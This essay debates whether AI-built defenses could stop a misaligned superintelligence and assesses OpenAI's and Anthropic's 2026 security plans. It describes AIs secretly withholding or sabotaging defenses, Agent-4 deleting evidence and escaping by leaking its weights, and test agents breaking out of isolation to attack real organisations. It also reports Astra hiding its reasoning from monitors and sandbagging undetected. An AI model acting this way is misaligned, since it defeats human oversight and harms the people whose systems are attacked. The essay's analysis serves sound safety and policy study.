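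This removes the conflict between "AI can build superb defenses" and "people don't have superb defenses," but it adds a premise about what happens to the competitors. Kokotajlo said that, as far as he remembered, the scenario doesn't specify what happens to them. A reader who assumed that a dozen other companies were still in business in 2029 had good reason to ask why none of them was selling virus detectors.

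The scenario partly supports him. In August 2027, American companies together have 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and the White House has a plan to seize the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share from 20 to 50 percent. Anyone with less than that would have trouble building an independent superintelligence in time. But governments don't have to carry out such plans, and concentrating chips in one company wouldn't by itself stop a smaller company from developing air filters with a weaker AI.

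#### Withholding the defenses

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that if the AIs in the coalition saw a defensive technology as a serious obstacle, they could fail to invent it or invent a poor version. He doubted that more competition would help much, since even hundreds of leading companies would probably train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

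Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might improve, wondered whether the AIs could hold back without being detected. He described a test in which OpenBrain's employees ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts think of a great project that the AI left out, the employees have reason to suspect that it held back and can train it not to do so again.

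The test would catch an AI that pretended not to know something people already knew, but it would be much less useful against one that withheld an invention no human had thought of or gave a valuable project too few resources. Davidson himself doubted that OpenBrain would make this much effort. Kokotajlo compared the employees' position to the public's position toward OpenAI today. If someone drew up ten excellent reforms to keep the company from gaining too much power and it didn't adopt them, nobody would treat that as proof that it was evil. Similarly, the AIs could fund impressive defensive projects and leave out only the ones that would stop them.

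Lukas Finnveden, another participant, objected that if everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defenses, they would have far more influence over their AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had imagined a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about China, with only a few suspicious employees. Whether people notice missing defenses depends largely on whether the people in charge are looking for them, and the 6–4 vote in the scenario suggests that most of them aren't.

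Withholding defenses may be harder in medicine than Kokotajlo allowed. An AI could cure cancer without providing software that is safe from hackers, because the two have little to do with each other. But a method for making the immune system attack tumors might also help it attack viruses. Buterin thought a world that had cured aging would probably have a wearable device to make and inject treatments for new infections. An AI that supplied the cures would have to explain why such a device was impossible, or sabotage it without anyone checking.

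#### Proofs from a liar

Formal verification seems to let people safely use software written by an untrustworthy AI, because the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. OpenBrain could ask Agent-4 for software with proofs and reject any that failed the check. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that this would fail against a superintelligence, which would exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what the proven tool does.

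Buterin's examples support part of that worry. The checking software may have bugs, and a person still has to read the final statement. He described one such statement as barely readable. An AI model he was using once replaced the statement it was supposed to prove with an easier one. He treats this as a nuisance, because a careful user would notice. But if an AI chose its substitutions to escape notice, that careful reading would be the only defense.

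Ruthenis's certainty that every such tool would contain a trap goes beyond the evidence. Proof checkers can be small, several teams can write their own, and people could finish them before superintelligence exists. For a simple property, such as two programs giving the same answer, a person can understand what is being proved without the AI's help. Proofs from an untrusted AI are therefore much safer to rely on for a small core with simple goals than for a system whose purpose is hard to state.

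### A secure country can still lose

Buterin didn't claim that people would win a war with a superintelligence. He argued that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose. Suppose success would gain it *G* and failure would cost it *K*. Attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than

*K* / (*G* + *K*)

If an AI would lose 50 times as much from a failed attack as it would gain from a successful one, attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 98 percent. Consensus-1 already has most of the world and wants only the space people occupy, so modest defenses might make it wait.

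Kokotajlo agreed that good defenses could prevent a sudden, total victory, and he admitted that real events would probably be messier than his ending. But he denied that defenses would save anyone in the end. He argued that even if France's power grid and networks were immune to superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the United States and China, whose economies would by then be far ahead of the rest of the world's. If the AI is confident of winning the longer war, its chance of success is close to 100 percent even if its first attack fails.

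This limits what secure software can accomplish. Someone can believe both that defenders will win every contest over computers and that AI will take over the world by other means. To deter a war as well, France would need weapons, or allies with weapons, that Consensus-1 doesn't control. Buterin's condition about local control of security was meant to meet this need. Finnveden doubted that American police forces with their own AIs could stand up to the national military. He thought the military could use AIs from several companies, but that those AIs might all be hostile and divide the gains among themselves.

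### Who holds the defensive AI, and how far behind?

Most of these disagreements would disappear if the two sides agreed on who had a trustworthy AI and how far it lagged behind the leader. In Buterin's scenario, the second-strongest AI installs filters, sensors and lamps in people's buildings, and a "slightly less" superintelligent analyzer protects them from persuasion. Kokotajlo replies that no such AI exists by then. In his race ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, and OpenBrain's only close rival, DeepCent, raced just as hard.

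He feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind would also lose, because the stronger one could invent a strategy the weaker one hadn't considered or sabotage its defenses. The scenario gives some idea of the size of that gap, since OpenBrain's AIs make algorithmic progress about 10 times faster in June 2027 and 50 times faster in September. The table shows how many years of ordinary algorithmic progress a lag represents at each pace.

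| Defender's lag | At the June pace | At the September pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 4 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 25 years |

These figures overstate a lag that began when progress was slower, and they leave out chips. But they explain why defense officials in the story consider whether a six-month lead would be enough to make an opponent "blind and defenseless".

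Davidson nevertheless thought a six-month lag would be fine, since taking over the world and building physical defenses both take years. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. A defender six months behind would have superintelligence by June 2028 and then two years to install filters. If nobody stops the defender from working, that time matters more in this case than how many years of ordinary progress separate the two sides.

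How much the lag matters therefore depends on the defense. It hardly matters for a program with proven properties, because even a stronger AI can't violate a property that really holds. It can make the defender lose a contest to find flaws, win arguments or command drones, where each side's success depends on the other's skill. Filters and vaccines fall in between. Once in place, they work without anyone having to outwit the attacker, but the stronger AI may design a pathogen to get past them.

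Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead throughout the rapid improvement. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to take more than three months, which would put that company too far behind the leader.

#### A rival one month behind

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) considers a similar case. OpenBrain begins 2027 with two American rivals one month behind, and one of them, Elaris Labs, builds a trustworthy AI called Elara-3. The US government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. Agent-4 has already deleted the worst evidence from its records, so human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the president shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

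Agent-4 survives because it let Chinese hackers steal its weights, and it later copies itself out of China. In November 2027 it publishes its weights across the internet. More than a dozen governments begin using Agent-4, and it secretly breaks into the military software of countries that don't put it in charge. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, and much of that depends on turning people against one another. Waiting would not help, because the United States has more chips and would soon make Elara-3 far more capable than they are. They settle for three-quarters of outer space and leave Earth to Elara-3.

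Humanity survives, which is what Buterin's argument predicts if a trustworthy AI is close behind. But ordinary countries' security cannot stop Agent-4, and the rescue comes from a treaty that shuts down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, not from secure code. The scenario is also weak evidence about the effect of competition alone, because it assumes that making AI trustworthy is somewhat easier and that the US government reacts more competently. Its main author was more optimistic than his colleagues about making AI trustworthy. Without Elara-3, the close race might only have produced more hostile AIs.

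Davidson thought even hostile AIs might betray one another, since one of them could win a better deal by reporting the others to people. Finnveden put the chance that humans would make a credible enough offer below 50 percent, supposing that such an offer could prevent a takeover. The possible cases compare as follows:

| Who holds a trustworthy AI | Likely result for defense |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and a few hostile AIs cooperate | They withhold or weaken defenses (Kokotajlo, Demski) |
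| Nobody, but the hostile AIs compete | People may be able to bargain with one of them (Davidson), or the AIs collude (Finnveden) |
| An independent group, six months behind | The stronger AI probably wins (Kokotajlo), or there is enough time to build defenses (Davidson) |
| An independent group, one month behind | The AIs settle, at great cost to people (AI Futures Project) |

Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected that people often fail to build defenses they could have built, which would be a problem even if a trustworthy AI existed. He asked where people could find an AI to talk them out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built one beforehand. Similarly, a second-strongest AI might be able to put filters in every building by 2030 but have no customers for them in 2029.

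### Spreading AI while restricting hardware

Buterin drew two policy conclusions that sound opposed. He wants powerful AI to spread widely, because he thinks defense is hopeless if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore considers it risky to treat open-source AI as bad, and Kokotajlo agreed. But he also wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence, probably through a treaty regulating the most advanced hardware. If AI helps defenders, restricting the hardware that produces it would seem to weaken defense.

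Buterin's concern about the gap explains both policies. Spreading existing models helps weaker actors catch up, and limiting the largest machines keeps the leader from getting much further ahead. A government could, without contradiction, let a hospital download last year's model and forbid companies to build data centers a hundred times larger than today's. Buterin explicitly said that being open source was not enough reason for him to support faster progress at the frontier. Slower progress also gives people time to install defenses, and he acknowledged that his arguments become stronger the later superintelligence arrives.

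The two policies depend on each other more than he said. If a treaty failed and OpenBrain pulled ahead with secret models, published models that were six months old might not protect anyone. If the treaty exempted armed forces, as he feared they would demand, it would restrict everyone except the group he considered the main source of danger.

They also hinder each other in places. Published models and methods make it easier for a cheater to get near the frontier with fewer chips. And if security favors defenders, a secret AI project can keep foreign hackers out, so inspectors lose one way of finding it. They would have to rely on visits and on the size and power needs of data centers. Buterin opposes a single power watching everybody, but mutual inspection of a few hundred large sites would be much less intrusive.

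Buterin saw a benefit in the overlap between the two policies, since much of the secure hardware needed for defense would also help verify a treaty. He is only partly right, because a hospital has no reason to tamper with its own chips but a government under a treaty might, and the cheap attacks of 2025 showed how much an owner can do. Checking that a factory built a chip to its design would help in both cases, but preventing tampering by the owner is a separate and harder problem.

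The larger difficulty is that nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer publishes them, while air filters and sensors take years to install. Another participant in Kokotajlo's discussion noted that people already remove the safeguards from open models. Buterin's position is most consistent if governments decide which models developers may publish based on the defenses already in place. For cybersecurity, that might mean releasing a powerful bug finder after developers have used it on the most important software. For biology, it might mean waiting until the filters are running, which could be long after the model is out of date.

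## Do AI developers' own plans rest on conflicting assumptions?

Buterin's position requires someone to decide which models are safe to release, given the defenses that already exist. In 2026 the companies that build the strongest models made most of these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models are dangerously good at hacking, yet they keep those models on their own computers and sell access to the models. Their plans depend on those computers being more secure than the systems their models can already break into.

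### Hacking ability and weight security on paper

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Its models' success rate in hacking competitions rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent that November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cyber for the first time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. It assigned that rating on September 1.

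OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. One is to find zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

To test the first ability, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a target's source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release's sandbox. Within 12 hours it also found flaws in an operating system and used one to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. An intruder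 with an employee's stolen login needs that control to reach files the employee can't open.

OpenAI is much less specific about protecting Astra's weights. It lists access controls, restrictions on outgoing data, monitoring and special measures to detect copying, but doesn't say which attackers these should stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, adds encryption, approval by several people and staff screening, but doesn't name an attacker either. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI expects to stop a criminal syndicate, a foreign intelligence agency or neither.

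*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had recommended that OpenAI say which attackers it planned to withstand and ideally keep SL5 within reach. It also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model. When Astra approached that level, the company added encryption and stricter controls and paused internal work that didn't comply. By August 18 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

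OpenAI says its internal report on safeguards contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to hide how the defenses work but a weak reason not to name the attackers, because Anthropic has named them publicly.

Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The security half of ASL-3 protects model weights against non-state attackers. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but that same month Anthropic expanded this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The insider-assisted theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* would therefore have fallen outside ASL-3's scope.

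In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explained that some protections, such as preventing states from misusing its models, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers. It includes security near RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry.

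Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. For a model that greatly helps cyberattackers, it recommends about SL2, which should stop individual professional hackers. It recommends higher levels mainly for models that speed up AI research.

| Date | Document | Attackers that weight security should stop |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 report for Claude Opus 4 | Non-state attackers |
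| May 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | None named |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's policy, company plan | As for ASL-3, or better |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's policy, industry recommendation for automated AI research | Everyone, including teams backed by the strongest states |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra | None named |

Anthropic's policy ties its strictest security recommendations to models that help make novel biological or chemical weapons or automate AI research. None of its four capability thresholds is about hacking, so a model could become the best in the world at hacking without triggering any of them. The policy is consistent with Amodei's view that sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer, since Anthropic never claims that its weights are safe from the strongest states. The company acknowledges that its plan leaves this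 gap open.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry also has a gap. For automated AI research, Anthropic wants a developer to show that even teams backed by "top-tier states" won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. It says this would probably take security near SL4. But only SL5 is meant to stop a strong state's top-priority operations, and a state would make stealing a model that can do AI research a top priority. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who haven't joined a credible safety regime. SL4 might be enough if China had joined one, but if it hadn't, the recommended level would be one step too low to stop the state-backed teams that the recommendation covers.

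### What "hardened" means

OpenAI says that Astra can break into "many well-protected systems", but it is relying on its own systems not being among them. It could reply that its internal systems are better protected than a browser, and the system card contains some evidence for this.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges with real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges Irregular labelled "Elite".

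This only weakly supports a distinction between hardened and fully hardened systems. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving each Elite challenge, it would fail all seven about 6 percent of the time, because (2/3)<sup>7</sup> is 0.059. The result is good evidence that Astra can't routinely beat such targets, but poor evidence that it never could. It also holds only for September 2026. OpenAI's models went from solving 15 percent of Irregular's challenges to 38 percent in one generation, and a company that keeps its weights for two years will face attackers who use later models.

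OpenAI also tested Astra on software similar to what it runs internally. The 22 challenges covered programs that run code, programs that read files, and proxies that control what data may leave. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, because containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines surround the programs that run code. It uses the test to find where strengthening the first layer would help.

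This reply is sound as far as it goes. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through each of four layers. One attempt then succeeds only 1 time in 16, or about 6 percent. But an AI can try many times. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (15/16)<sup>20</sup>

or 72 percent. In practice, attempts aren't independent, since a layer without flaws stops all of them. Still, four imperfect layers mainly buy time, and the defender has to notice a failed attempt and react before the next. OpenAI's reply therefore depends partly on how well it detects intruders, which the incidents of 2026 tested.

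### Giving defenders the strongest tools first

OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, assumes that the same AI skills help attackers and defenders. If both sides will get these skills, the obvious response is to give them to defenders first.

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers gets Astra's most advanced cyber functions first, and a program called Daybreak Blue then extends access to more defenders. Everyone else gets a model that refuses much of this advanced cyber work. Anthropic has followed a similar plan with its Mythos models.

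Astra completed 92 percent of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real) under Daybreak Blue, the access for approved defenders, and 2.4 percent under standard access. For simulated attacks on a system whose owner has agreed to them, the figures were 76.9 and 7.4 percent. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

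The plan has one clear advantage over publishing the weights or giving copies to trusted organizations. Defenders use the model on OpenAI's servers, so each new defender adds an account rather than another copy of the weights. A criminal who takes over an account can use the model's functions only until OpenAI notices. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires extra account protection for individual members of Daybreak Blue. But more accounts give criminals more chances to take one over. If 200 organizations each had an independent 1 percent risk a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one did would be 87 percent.

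Defenders benefit from going first only if the weights stay secret, rivals lag behind, and defenders repair their systems before the rivals catch up.

#### If the weights leak

Most of the difference between a tester's access and an ordinary customer's comes from separate programs, run by OpenAI, that watch the conversation and block dangerous answers. A thief running the weights elsewhere would leave these programs out. Some protection would remain, because OpenAI also trained Astra itself to refuse. In tests without the outside programs, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cyber requests written to get past its training, compared with 59 percent for Sol. This is a large improvement, but a thief can keep asking. If each try had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten tries worked. The thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing,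 as people already do with open models.

Astra is also harder to contain than a model that only the company's own researchers use. OpenAI calls it the most capable model it has "ever broadly deployed", and limits on outgoing data protect least when a model has to send answers to many customers.

#### How far rivals lag

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that models with published weights trail the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, anyone could download a model with similar cyber skills between early January and early April 2027. Its developer might restrict it at first, but nobody could supervise how people used it once they had downloaded it.

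The estimate came before Astra, and an average over many tasks may not apply to the hardest ones. Open models might take much longer to break into a hardened browser than to solve competition problems. But the defenders' head start can't be longer than the lag. Rival companies with secret models, and the states that can reach them, may be closer behind than the makers of open models. The head start also begins only when defenders get access. By August 7, OpenAI had a version of Astra capable enough to alarm it, but it planned to widen access to Daybreak Blue only after the September launch. If rivals kept working, each week spent making Astra safe to release left defenders a week less to use it.

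Anthropic also relies on the same lag when it refuses to commit to pausing alone, on the grounds that developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace. That argument is strongest if rivals are close behind, whereas releasing to defenders first works best if they are far behind. Both arguments can hold at once, since a six-month lead might be long enough to repair important software but too short for a pause to achieve much. The range in which both hold is narrow, however, and a company that defended its release plan by citing a two-year lead would undermine its reason for not pausing.

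Anthropic partly recognizes this. It promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model. But "highly capable" here means able to automate AI research, so a long lead in hacking alone wouldn't trigger the promise.

#### Whether defenders patch in time

Finding a flaw helps a hospital only after the software's maker has written a fix and the hospital has installed it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a fix was released to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8 percent were still open after a year.

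Suppose that defenders with early access need two months to find the flaws, and that the makers need another month to write fixes. If half of the remaining systems install a fix every 55 days, the share still open after *t* days is

(1/2)<sup>*t*/55</sup>

| Lag of open-weight models | Time left to install fixes | Systems still open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 69% |
| 5 months | 2 months | 47% |
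| 6 months | 3 months | 32% |
| 7 months | 4 months | 22% |

Most systems would still be unpatched when attackers got an equivalent model at the short end of the institute's estimate, and about a fifth would be at the long end. The formula also underestimates how many systems stay unpatched, since it leaves only 1 percent after a year and Verizon found 8 percent. Power stations and water systems take longer to patch, so a larger share of them would still be vulnerable.

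The figures predate models like Astra, which can write fixes as well as find flaws. OpenAI asked Astra for reports and patches after its browser and operating-system tests, and withheld the products' names because some systems might remain unpatched. AI could shorten the first two stages to days, but it can do less to shorten the last stage, which often depends on testing, permission and staff. More discoveries also mean more fixes to install. Irregular estimated that a successful attack with Astra cost about a third as much as one with Sol.

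The plan therefore works well for software with few makers and automatic updates, such as browsers and phones, where a four-month head start may be plenty. Based on published figures, the head start appears too short for equipment that owners update by hand, and a developer who counts on it there is relying on an unsupported distinction.

### When the isolation failed

Before releasing a model, companies test its dangerous skills on computers that are supposed to be cut off from the outside world. They rely on this isolation when they say they can safely develop a model they wouldn't yet sell.

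From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents had probably done it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Astra was not among these agents.

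On July 30 Anthropic disclosed something similar. According to Anadolu Agency, three of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one) had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

Anthropic believed that its tests were sealed off, but a setup mistake meant that they weren't, and exposing this weakness took no superhuman hacking. Upload limits and sealed networks protect weights only if people install them correctly, and an insider or a careless engineer can undo them. A plan that works with perfect configuration has to be judged by how often companies get the configuration right.

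#### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is plausible, but the agents weren't running under those safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. A company is only as secure as the least protected place where a dangerous model can run. So OpenAI's reply explains the failure but doesn't show that its other internal systems were safer than an ordinary company's.

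The rest of OpenAI's response was more substantial. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. It required stronger isolation for any program that runs model-written code, and designed its networks so that compromising one part wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. In a test modelled on the incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its problem, Sol without safeguards attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

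Press Trust of India reported that on September 20, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. The harm was small compared with July's, but the incident happened a month after OpenAI had described its stronger isolation, which suggests that neither the better-behaved models nor the new barriers were yet reliable.

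Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies accepted major disruption to fix their isolation, which is evidence that they take isolation seriously and that they had overrated it.

#### What this means for the weights

In all of these incidents, models escaped their test environments and got into other people's computers. That didn't require copying weights, which companies may guard much more closely than a test machine. The incidents are better evidence about detection. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the July attack to trace it to its own agents. That would be soon enough to catch a thief slowed by OpenBrain's 10-megabit limit, but days too late if the thief had an ordinary data center connection.

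OpenAI has since tightened this considerably. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting dangerous behavior by a model. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to stop the work if they can't. In that hour, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could still send 4.5 terabytes. Fast monitoring therefore doesn't replace slow connections, though the two together could make a theft very difficult.

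A lack of reported thefts of model weights would be weak evidence that none have happened. A thief may leave no trace, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI has declined to share its security incidents in the past. When the company rewrote its rules after July, it had a chance to commit to reporting them. To judge whether weight security works, an outside researcher would need a record of attempts and failures, like the one Slayton found missing for the National Security Agency's exercise.

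### Models that guard other models

OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. This gives it a clearer answer to the charge of inconsistency. If Astra is good enough to break into most systems, it is also good enough to find the holes in OpenAI's own systems, and most attackers don't have access to it. OpenAI already uses its models to attack its research environment continuously and repairs the flaws they find. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the company is trying to find nearly all of its flaws before anyone else looks for them.

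The answer works well against outsiders who lag behind. But it depends on the same lead as defenders-first release, so a state that stole the weights or built a comparable model would end both the advantage and the secrecy. The answer is weaker against the model itself. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 guards OpenBrain's network while working against the company.

OpenAI defends against such a model by having other programs read its reasoning and watch its actions. But Astra's reasoning has become harder to rely on. OpenAI measured how often models could shape their written reasoning when told to, for example by alternating capital and small letters throughout. Among reasoning of similar length, Sol succeeded 16.1 percent of the time and Astra 60.9 percent. When OpenAI told it to hide, Astra could sometimes get past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately do badly on tests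 without being noticed.

In these tests, people ordered the model to deceive them. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative, to break rules on its own. Monitors also catch much more when they see what a model does as well as what it writes. In OpenAI's tests of Sol, a monitor designed for the task and shown the full record caught nearly every sabotage attempt. The company found no sign that Astra could carry out complicated reasoning in secret. The evidence therefore supports watching actions as a safeguard for now, but OpenAI's own measurements show that reading a model's reasoning is becoming less effective.

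The monitors also have to keep up with the models they watch. A weaker monitor may miss behavior too complex for it to interpret, and an equally strong one may share the watched model's faults, since both come from the same company and similar training. OpenAI treats the model's good behavior as the main protection and monitoring as the backup, and hopes that future models will never trigger the monitors. It can't rely on good behavior from a foreign thief, so preventing theft depends entirely on security controls, and OpenAI hasn't told the public which thieves those controls are meant to stop.
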